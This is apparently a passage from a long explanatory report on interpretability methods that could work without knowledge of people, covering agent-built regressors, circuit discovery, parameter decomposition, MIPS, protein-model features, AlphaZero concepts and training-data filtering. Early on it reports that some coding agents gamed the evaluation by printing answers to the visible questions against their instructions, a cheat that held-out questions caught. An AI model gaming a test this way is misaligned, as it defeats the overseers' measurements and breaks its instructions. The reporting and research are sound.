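*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human reader with a language model. The models being explained are regressors, programs that learn to predict a number from a table of data, and each one prints a text summary of itself. A coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, repeatedly rewrites the regressor to improve both its predictions on 65 datasets and the share of questions that GPT-4o can answer correctly from the summary alone.

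For example, Singh and colleagues generate data from y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and an ordinary linear regressor prints

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

GPT-4o then has to give the regressor's prediction for x₀ = 2 when the other inputs are zero, which is 5.97. Other questions ask which input matters most, or which value of x₀ would produce a given output. GPT-4o got the last kind wrong for this regressor, even though the equation contains the answer.

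The agents found regressors that were both accurate and easy for GPT-4o to read. GPT-4o could answer 17 per cent of the questions with TabPFN, the existing model with the best predictions, and 71 per cent with HingeEBM, one of the new regressors, which predicted almost as well.

Some of the coding agents cheated by making the regressor print answers in its summary to the 43 of 200 questions they could see, although their instructions forbade this. Singh and colleagues detected the cheating with the 157 questions they had held back, because GPT-4o could not answer nearly as many of those. A subtler problem is that, for eight of ten selected regressors, the agent optimised the display separately from the predictor. HingeEBM prints one slope for some inputs but predicts with a more complicated function, so its reader learns a useful simplification of the program.

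These tests check whether GPT-4o gives the right number, so its approval doesn't affect the results. In that respect the method avoids the audit argument. A later experiment does rely on GPT-4o's approval. GPT-4o scored data-analysis agents on correctness, completeness and clarity, though it had experts' analyses to compare with, and access to the new regressors raised the agents' scores by 8 to 73 per cent.

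The method replaces the human reader with a language model trained on human writing. The coding agents favoured short summaries with fixed limits on their complexity, which suit GPT-4o and would probably suit people too. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated well with GPT-4o's (0.83 and 0.85), but all three are language models and may share weaknesses. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures what humans can understand.

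For regressors, the reader probably does not need knowledge of people. A system trained only on mathematics could substitute 2 for x₀, although Singh and colleagues did not test one. Knowledge of people would matter for a label such as "expressions of regret", because a language-model reader needs the concept of regret, just as the judges of feature labels needed the concepts in theirs.

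## Explaining language models without a language model as interpreter

An ordinary program can also explain a language model. It runs the subject model, changes parts of it, measures the effect and outputs a graph, a list of rules or a set of weights. Such programs provide the most direct evidence on whether a system that knows nothing about people could interpret a language model.

Labeling part of a network usually combines two tasks. *Finding structure* means establishing which parts of the network matter, how they connect and what they compute. *Naming* means linking a part to something outside the network, for example by saying that a feature represents regret. OpenAI's tables of average activations per token showed a very simple kind of structure without naming anything. Other programs find much more structure.

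### Turning a neuron into a graph

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method, Neuron2Graph, which starts from the 20 training texts that activate a neuron most.

1. In each text, the program finds the token with the highest activation, called the pivot. It discards everything else, then adds the preceding tokens back one at a time until the pivot's activation is at least half of what it was.
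2. It replaces each remaining token with padding and calculates that token's importance, 1 − a′/a, where a is the pivot's activation before the replacement and a′ is its activation afterwards. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, but its explanation only works this way round.)
3. It swaps the important tokens for likely alternatives and keeps each new text that still produces at least half the activation.
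4. It merges the results into a graph whose paths run through the important context tokens to the pivot. Unimportant tokens become wildcards.

The alternatives in step 3 come from DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in missing words, so Neuron2Graph uses some knowledge from human text. But DistilBERT only proposes words, and the neuron's activation determines which ones the program keeps. Trying every token in the vocabulary would remove the need for a language model but take far more computation.

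Because a graph predicts activations, researchers can test it without a judge. Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one graphics card. They built each neuron's graph from ten of its texts and tested it on the other ten. The table gives F1 scores for predicting where a neuron is strongly active.

| Layer | Graph | Table of single tokens | Table of tokens with the five before them |
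|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs do better than both tables in every layer, but their scores fall steeply with depth. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to abstract concepts that many different words can express, and a graph only matches exact tokens. The test was also fairly easy, since its texts were among the 20 that activate each neuron most strongly, and the model's activation function makes neurons more likely to respond to one thing.

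One neuron in layer 4 responds to "category: reptiles" when the token "idae" has appeared earlier, and its graph records this correctly. A reader who knows that animal family names end in -idae, as in Gekkonidae, will recognise text about geckos and their relatives, but the graph contains only the tokens.

### Finding a circuit by cutting connections

A graph of one neuron does not show how components work together. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divide the manual search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to measure success. Then they decide which units to study, such as attention heads. Finally, they patch activations repeatedly to find the connections that matter for the behaviour. The ACDC algorithm automates this third step.

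ACDC treats the network as a graph G whose edges are the connections between components. It starts with a complete copy, H, and works backwards from the output. At each component it cuts the incoming edges one at a time, by patching in each edge's value from a contrasting prompt. An edge stays cut if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the reduced graph's predictions are from the full model's. A higher threshold τ produces a smaller circuit.

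On the greater-than task, which uses sentences about the years of a war, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five component types in their account. ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. On two tiny networks built to run known programs, it did badly when it replaced activations with values from contrasting prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros instead. It also tended to miss attention heads that work against the correct answer.

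The output is a list of edges, and the researchers still have to work out what each component does. Haklay and colleagues used Claude to do this.

Cutting edges one by one is slow, so most successors use gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once as

(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

where e is the edge's value on the original prompt, e′ is its value on the contrasting prompt, and L is the measure of success. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, lists several more variants.

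*MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program to remove edges, rewarding it when the remaining circuit still reproduces the behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, the program found circuits for new ones without a new search. Here too, training seems able to replace some research knowledge.

### Rules for what an attention head computes

An edge shows that one component affects another, but not how. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to write the computation down as rules. They train a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small, then explain each output feature u in terms of the features that enter the head. Two scores come directly from the head's weights:

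value score of k = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attention score of q and k = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

Here d_k is the direction of feature k at an earlier token, and d_q is the direction of feature q at the current token. The attention score measures how strongly q makes the head attend to k. The value score measures how much k then raises u.

If both scores are high, the pair forms a *skip-gram rule*. One example is [If] … [then] → u, meaning u is active on "then" when "If" came earlier. If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the pair forms an *absence rule*, in which k draws attention away from the tokens that would have activated u. Competition between the two can produce a *counting rule*. For example, one feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times.

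To extract the rules, a program takes the 100 input features with the highest value scores. For each one, it takes the 100 features that attend to it most, which gives 10,000 pairs. It ranks the pairs by the product of their scores, or by a gradient measured on a small sample of text. About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. As with detection scores, the test used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, and the active texts were those that activated each feature most strongly.

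Absence rules identify words that suppress a feature, which labels tend to miss. One feature is active near the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", and a language model that saw its strongest examples would probably label it "URLs". But if "twitter" appears in the text, it attracts the head's attention and suppresses the feature. A labeller who sees only activating examples is unlikely to notice which word is missing from them. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect for first-layer features by adding suppressing words to the start of texts, and the activation fell further with each copy.

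In the first layer, every input corresponds to a token, so the program can write its rules in words, such as "Vancouver … speaks → English". To shorten a list of such rules to "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", someone has to know what the cities have in common. In later layers, the inputs are features that need descriptions too. The output feature has no formal description in any layer, and Friedman and colleagues suggest using examples instead.

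### Splitting up the weights

Neurons, heads and autoencoder features may not be the units in which a network computes, so *parameter decomposition* looks for units in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the original method, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights and trains them so that the network needs only a few for each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the compute this takes and applies the method to somewhat larger toy models.

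The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works on a complete language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each *subcomponent* U_c V_cᵀ responds to one direction in the incoming activations, V_c, and writes to one direction in the output, U_c. Δ is a small remainder. A second network assigns every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. The program then multiplies the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1 and measures how much the model's output changes. A subcomponent with g = 1 has to stay intact, while one with g = 0 should be partly or fully removable without changing the output much.

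Training keeps the change in output small for random values of m and for the worst values an optimiser can find. The search for the worst values is needed because two subcomponents may cancel each other out. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged and make them look unimportant, but removing only one would change it. Training also minimises the importances, penalises subcomponents that are important very often, and shrinks Δ.

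The model uses about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 matter at any one token. With only those, it predicts text about as well as the original model did after 12 per cent of its training, so the decomposition leaves out a good deal.

Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that make the model predict "her" after "The princess lost". The full model gives this word a probability of 0.586.

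| Subcomponents marked as important | Probability of "her" with the others removed | Probability with the worst partial removal found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are far from a full account of what the network does. In them, one path appears to carry femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and the other to detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely, but the prediction collapses when parts of the remaining subcomponents stay switched on. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the circuits literature has the same problem. Their own decomposition also fails when the optimiser searches longer for harmful removals. Even so, in a post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they describe the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about.

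VPD's decomposition needs no language model as interpreter. It returns numbered subcomponents such as 3.attn.o:281, which an automated labelling method then describes, though people supplied the name "femaleness". When the researchers read the examples themselves, they noticed some errors in the labels, which had missed, for instance, that two subcomponents mainly respond to tokens just after the start of a text. A language model also judged whether the texts on which a subcomponent is important belong together.

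### A rule and a label for the same feature

The invented regret feature, number 20,417, shows what a label adds, but the example needs a correction. Models like GPT-2 process text from left to right, so an activation on "wish" cannot depend on a later "had". In the corrected example, the feature is active on "had" in "I wish I had called her" and "if only we had left earlier". A program extracts the rules [wish] … [had] and [only] … [had], along with an absence rule for texts that contain "Lyrics", while a language model writes the label "expressions of regret".

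| Text | Feature active? | Prediction from the rules | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I wish I had called her | yes | yes | yes |
| The only key he had was bent | no | yes | no |
| I should never have sold the house | yes | no | yes |
| Lyrics: oh, I wish I had stayed | no | no | yes |

The program could add a rule for the house sentence only after processing a similar one, whereas the label already covers it. But regret gives no reason to expect the feature to switch off after "Lyrics".

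Rules and labels therefore fail in different ways, so a careful interpreter would want both. A person could often write the label from the rules, but could not do this for 10,000 components.

### What people choose before the program runs

A program that has no concepts of its own may still depend on those of the people who set it up. For the greater-than circuit, people had to notice that GPT-2 completes year ranges correctly, write the sentences, choose contrasting prompts that favour no particular ending, and decide how to measure success. ACDC automated only the search for the circuit's edges.

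*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and searches for a circuit for a human concept, the difference between living and non-living things. The researchers use pairs of prompts that differ in animacy and run EAP-IG on four language models. They keep the smallest circuit whose *faithfulness* is at least 85 per cent, where

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_contrast) / (m_original − m_contrast)

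and m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The subscripts refer to the original prompt, the contrasting prompt, and the contrasting prompt with the circuit's values restored from the original. The search requires no understanding of animacy, but the prompts already contain the distinction, so the circuit has a name before the program finds it.

A badly chosen set of prompts can also produce a circuit that doesn't correspond to any single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixes prompts from pairs of tasks. The table gives faithfulness for one such pair, arithmetic and the task about Mary and John, in one language model.

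| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Mary and John | 0.15 | 1.06 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The two separate circuits hardly work on each other's task, but the mixed circuit scores well on both. A researcher could not tell from its score that it combines two mechanisms. An interpreter that did not know the difference between adding numbers and giving presents might easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

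The choice of test also matters. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a fourth method repeatedly, and found that the worse of two circuits sometimes scores higher on faithfulness, even when both are the same size and come from the same method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the algorithm did not choose, which can make a circuit look better than it is.

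Neuron2Graph, rule extraction and VPD need less preparation because they use a general sample of text and don't require anyone to specify a task. Researchers still make a human choice when they pick a sentence about a princess to study. VPD's importance network also learns from the subject model's activations on human text. To predict which subcomponents matter after "princess" and after "prince", it has to learn something about the difference between them. This is a small example of what Kumar and Garrabrant call an implicit human model.

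### Using parts that have no names

Running the subject model shows exactly whether a feature is active on a given text, so this doesn't require a name for the feature. Predictions are useful for texts that nobody has run through the model. Neuron2Graph's graphs can make these predictions, but less accurately in later layers. The circuit of six subcomponents also predicted "her" after "The lady lost", so it generalised to at least one new sentence. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work in which circuits generalised poorly to examples chosen to make them fail.

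Unnamed structure looks well suited to detecting anomalies, because a program can measure how unusual something is without understanding it. The program could record which subcomponents matter on ordinary text and flag any input that depends on a rare combination of them. No one seems to have tested this with Neuron2Graph, ACDC, attention rules or VPD. Such a detector would presumably also flag rare dialects and unfamiliar programming languages, which someone would have to separate from real problems.

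The evidence is better for methods that remove or change a component. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed subcomponent 3.attn.o:281, the model's top prediction for the princess's pronoun changed from "her" to "his". In another test, removing two subcomponents lowered the probability of the correct closing bracket after "< u , v" from 0.547 to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions towards other closing symbols. A program could have chosen these subcomponents by removing each one in turn and measuring the effect on the expected word or bracket.

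They also edited a subcomponent that is important on the first character of emoticons, changing the direction it writes to so that the model would finish every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix. With 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did, but it was no better on text in general. With 947 examples, it was better on both. The researchers say they cherry-picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons. The fine-tuning examples came from places where the subcomponent was important, so fine-tuning also relied on the decomposition.

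Both the removals and the emoticon edit started from an output that someone had specified. A developer who could specify which answers count as flattery might find and remove the responsible components in the same way, but someone would first have to suspect the model of flattery.

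## Interpreting models of algorithms, proteins and chess

Someone must know what flattery is before a program can help remove it from a language model. Networks that add numbers, predict protein sequences or learn chess through self-play avoid this problem because their training data contains no record of what people say or do. An interpreter with no information about people should therefore work best on such networks.

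### From a trained network to a program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns a small trained network into a short Python program. A language model can also write such programs, but it learned how from an enormous amount of human code. MIPS contains no language model and uses no human code as training data.

The networks are recurrent, meaning that they process a list one element at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next:

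hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input at step i, hᵢ is the state (a list of numbers) and yᵢ is the output. The functions f and g are small networks.

In one task, the network adds two binary numbers. At each step it receives one bit from each number, starting with the ones column, and has to output the corresponding bit of the sum. MIPS turns examples of such sums into a program in four steps.

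1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and training arrives at one of them more or less by chance. MIPS rewrites the weights in a standard form and rounds any that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It runs the network and records the states. For addition, 10,000 recorded states fall into four tight clusters, and two bits can take four values. MIPS has no way of knowing which cluster stands for which pair of bits, so it tries all 24 assignments and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.
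4. It writes out a table of how the state changes. With two bits of state and two bits of input, the table has only 16 rows, and MIPS looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce it.

The formulas it finds are

new a = b XOR c XOR d

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

where c and d are the incoming bits and a is the output bit. The XOR of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The table follows the program as it adds 3 (binary 011) and 1 (binary 001).

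| Column | Bit of 3 (c) | Bit of 1 (d) | Old b | Output (new a) | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the output is 100, which is binary for 4. Engineers call this program a ripple-carry adder, and it works the way people add in columns, with b as the carry. MIPS's output does not include the word "carry", but people can run and check the program without it. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a tool for proving that programs are correct, to verify that this one adds any binary numbers correctly, not just those in the tests. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about explanations that only look right therefore hardly applies here.

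For tasks with whole numbers, MIPS looks for evenly spaced states. If the states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the states probably stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Simplifying the weights matters a lot for these tasks. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, the program produced with simplification stores those five numbers and adds them. Without simplification, the program has variables that start at values like 198 and 483 and change by rules such as −b + c + 190.

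### Where MIPS stops working

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark. Its success depended heavily on the kind of formula each task required, which Michaud and colleagues list in the journal version of the paper.

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, over whole numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean, over bits | 15 | 10 |
| Other formulas over whole numbers, mostly found by brute-force search | 27 | 5 |
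| None that MIPS could be expected to find | 2 | 0 |

The brute-force search covers only formulas of up to six symbols. MIPS failed to extract programs for finding the largest number so far or for checking whether brackets balance. Some networks did not behave like a machine with a limited set of states. Those that report the most frequent number in a list, for instance, seem to keep a continuous quantity. In other cases, the search failed because noise had put a few wrong entries in the table, which a person could have ignored.

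OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks, and MIPS solved 32. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 missed, including simple simulations of gravity and of a spring, while GPT-4 solved 11 that MIPS missed. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 had three attempts and saw only one pair of ten-element lists, whereas MIPS trained its networks on batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot show MIPS to be better than a language model, and GPT-4 Turbo's result is weak evidence of how the much stronger models of 2026 would perform.

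The method would be hard to scale up as it stands. There are 24 ways to assign four clusters to two bits, but 40,320 ways to assign eight clusters to three bits, and about 21 trillion ways to assign 16 clusters to four bits. MIPS also has an advantage that nobody has with a language model, because it picks the smallest network that performs the task, and the researchers dropped any task that no network learned perfectly. The journal version, from December 2024, reports the same 32 successes as the February preprint and still lists larger networks and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as future work.

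Although MIPS uses no human code, people contributed to it in other ways. They chose the tasks, guessed that the states would represent bits or whole numbers, and gave the search its operations, such as absolute value and remainder. But all of this is mathematics, which a STEM-only AI would know.

### Matching protein features to a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Despite its name, it doesn't process human language. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the six layers of the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2. Each layer has 320 neurons, from which the autoencoder produces 10,240 features.

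To find out what the features mean, Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, a curated database that records what particular stretches of a protein are or do. They took 433 concepts from it, such as binding sites and zinc fingers. For each feature and concept, a program calculates an F1 score for how well the amino acids on which the feature is active match those that Swiss-Prot marks for the concept.

The ordinary F1 score underrates features that are precise but cover only a small part of a protein domain. One feature is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. All its activations on the 45 test proteins of this type were correct, but because it covered so little of each domain, its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count recall by domain, so that one correct activation anywhere in a domain is enough.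 This raises the feature's recall and F1 to 1.

They counted a match if the F1 exceeded 0.5 both on the proteins used to select the pair and on a separate set. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features.) Because there are 32 times as many features as neurons, the shares are closer, at about 25 per cent of features and 14 per cent of neurons. The variety of concepts is better evidence for the autoencoders, since their features matched 143 different concepts and the neurons only 15.

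A control experiment makes the matches more convincing. Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. These still found hundreds of features for individual amino acids, but none for the biological concepts in Swiss-Prot. So an autoencoder can find some order in the data even when the network has learned nothing, but the biological features depend on what ESM-2 learned.

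They also tested whether a few features influence ESM-2's predictions. Collagen-like proteins have the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features are active on this pattern. When the researchers amplified those features on a single glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position that the researchers changed.

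### Database entries compared with written descriptions

Matching features to a database requires only counting, but it cannot return a name that nobody has entered. Swiss-Prot concepts cover less than 20 per cent of the features across ESM-2's layers. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (2025) notes that the specialised Eukaryotic Linear Motif database holds only about 350 short functional patterns, and that identifying one by experiment is slow.

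A database name can also be too coarse to distinguish between features. Three features in one cluster matched the same type of barrel-shaped protein, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the best-scoring one is specific to that type, and the other two respond to barrel shapes more generally.

For features without a match, Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of 1,200 features, they gave it about 40 proteins on which the feature ranged from strongly active to inactive, along with a list of the active amino acids and Swiss-Prot's information about each protein. Claude wrote a description of the feature and a one-sentence summary. It then received the description and information about new proteins, and predicted how strongly the feature would be active on each one. This method is similar to the simulation score for neurons, but with one prediction per protein instead of one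 per token.

| | Matching to Swiss-Prot | Descriptions by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Where the name comes from | A fixed list of 433 concepts | Claude's knowledge and Swiss-Prot's text |
| Which features it can cover | Less than 20 per cent | Any that are active on enough proteins |
| What the test checks | Which amino acids activate the feature | How active the feature gets on a whole protein |
| Result | F1 above 0.5, by definition of a match | Median correlation of 0.72 |
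| Does the test need a language model? | No | Yes |

A correlation of 0.72 means the predictions account for about half of the variation. The test is fairly lenient, because Claude doesn't have to predict where in the protein the feature is active. Claude is also given information about each new protein, so if that information and the feature's description both mention the same enzyme family, it can predict a high activation by matching the text. However, how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot was barely correlated (0.11) with how well Claude described it, so Claude's descriptions seem to be useful for features that the database misses.

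The database was sometimes wrong, too. One feature is active on a pattern called the Nudix box, and it was strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot did not list that pattern. A second database, InterPro, did list it. An interpreter that treated Swiss-Prot as final would have counted this activation as an error.

Later work still relies on people for much of the naming. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for features associated with a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Researchers can identify the relevant features from a laboratory measurement without describing them in words. Working out what the features mean physically "still heavily relies on manual expert analysis", and the study suggests language models as a future replacement. *PLM-eXplain* instead splits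 a protein model's internal vectors into a part that corresponds to properties chosen by hand and a remainder that does not. The remainder is left unexplained but can still be used for predictions.

Claude's knowledge of regret or flattery presumably did not improve its protein descriptions, which required knowledge of biochemistry. A STEM-only model trained on the same biology might have done as well, but Simon and Zou did not test one.

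### Chess concepts taught through examples

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its network's activations.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a vector v in the space of AlphaZero's activations. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with one it considered worse. They then solved

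minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the activation t moves into the preferred continuation, zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in the worse one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. (As printed, v = 0 would satisfy this, so the calculation presumably also demands some minimum difference.) Suppose the activations had two entries, with values (3, 1) and (4, 1) along the better line and (1, 1) and (2, 1) along the worse one. The vector (1, 0) would meet the condition, because it picks out the entry that is always higher when AlphaZero plays well. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way.

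This procedure produces many vectors, and Schut and colleagues used two filters to discard most of the uninteresting ones. First, a concept had to be teachable. They showed another AI agent, which did not have the concept, positions that exemplify it and checked whether the agent improved faster at playing such positions. Random vectors produced no improvement. Second, a concept had to be new, so it had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

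Although the search used no human chess knowledge, the novelty test needed a record of human games, because a program cannot identify what would be new to people without some information about what they already do.

The concepts that passed were difficult to put into words. In one example, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and continue the attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers' closest label is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that such labels oversimplify.

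So the researchers taught the concepts with examples instead. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first chose moves in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and went on to new positions that illustrated the same concepts. After the teaching, their moves agreed with AlphaZero's more often, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

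Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement could come from practice with this type of puzzle or from a general feel for AlphaZero's style. It is also unclear whether the players learned what the vector represents. But the experiment does show that an explanation can be useful without a label. Kim and colleagues' imagined chess tutor, with its concept "super_chess_37", would add conversation and a model of the student to this method, though the grandmasters improved without them.

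### Why the methods might work on language models

A language model is also a set of matrices, and the mathematics is the same whatever the numbers represent. The autoencoder that Simon and Zou trained on ESM-2 follows a design made for language models. In both protein and language models, individual neurons tend to mix several concepts, and amplifying a feature changes the output predictably. ACDC and parameter decomposition already find structure in language models, so the argument from proteins is unnecessary for finding structure, as opposed to naming it.

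AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game. If it still represents human chess concepts, those concepts probably reflect something about chess and not just about the people who play it. Regret might likewise be a regularity that any good predictor of text has to represent, and a program might isolate it without being told about it. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a forum post about the chess work, links that work to Collin Burns's argument that methods which find concepts without human labels should scale to systems more capable than people.

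Teaching by example might be easier with a language model than with AlphaZero. The grandmasters had to learn a new idea, whereas a person who saw 20 sentences that activate the regret feature would only need to recognise an idea they already had. An interpreter without a concept of regret could choose the sentences and let the person name the feature. Like any labelling by hand, this would be too slow for millions of features.

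### Why they might not

In all three domains, something other than human judgement can settle whether an explanation is right. Researchers can check a sum, measure the temperature at which a protein melts, and test whether a chess plan keeps the advantage. They can also answer some questions about language models this way, such as whether a feature is active on a sentence. But whether the sentence is flattering or sincere depends on what somebody meant by it. An interpreter without knowledge of people could explain what activates a feature for flattery or sincerity, but could not tell which of the two the feature represented.

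The same difficulty affects the choice of what to study. AlphaZero's search ranks possible continuations of a game, and the nanobody researchers could use melting temperature as a guide. A language model's training objective ranks outputs too, but by probability, and a deceptive sentence can be as probable as an honest one.

The networks are also much simpler than language models. MIPS found four clusters of states in its adder, while Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model needed an average of 205 components for a single token. Some parts of a language model do perform tasks like MIPS's, such as closing brackets or comparing years, and these parts are the natural place to try such methods. But it is not known how much of the model they make up, and MIPS could not extract a program even for balanced brackets.

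The protein work suggests that an interpreter could label some features related to human behavior without containing a general model of people. A program that matches features to Swiss-Prot doesn't need a concept of a binding site, because it only compares where a feature is active with where the database marks binding sites. If people marked every expression of regret in a large collection of text, the same program could label feature 20,417 "regret" by relying on the human knowledge in those marks.

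Such a database would have gaps where they matter most to a safety researcher. Simon and Zou kept a concept only if their validation data contained more than 10 marked regions or 1,500 marked amino acids, and a rare kind of misbehaviour might not reach a similar threshold. People would also have to mark deception in text, which is harder than marking regret because a well-made lie looks like an honest statement.

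## Language-model interpreters with human knowledge removed

Developers might keep text about people out of a language model's training data to produce a model that knows little about people but still reasons and writes well. This would be an alternative to matching features to text that people have marked up. So far, developers have mostly tried such filtering with narrower subjects, such as medicine and hazardous biology.

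### Leaving a subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, leaving out text related to biological threats. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. The stronger filter removed every matching document, or 8.42 per cent of the main training data. A weaker version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage of training, and kept nearly half of them.

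The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

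The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. An interpreter with no concept of regret could presumably use a definition of it in the same way, but it would then no longer be ignorant of regret.

The models also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not a large amount in absolute terms. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information may not be the only reason for this resistance. Developers can increase it by actively suppressing a subject during training, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did with medicine in *DETER*.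 Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medicine from the training data while trying to keep the rest of biology. The most effective method replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder instead of discarding whole documents. Trained this way, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, slightly below normal on biology, and at normal levels on other subjects. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a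 type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. With filtered models, the classifiers distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as with unfiltered ones, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The researchers suspect that a filtered model mainly separates content that was in its training data from content that was not. An interpreter without knowledge of emotions might similarly detect that feature 20,417 concerns something unfamiliar, but be unable to identify it as regret or relief.

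### From one hazardous topic to people in general

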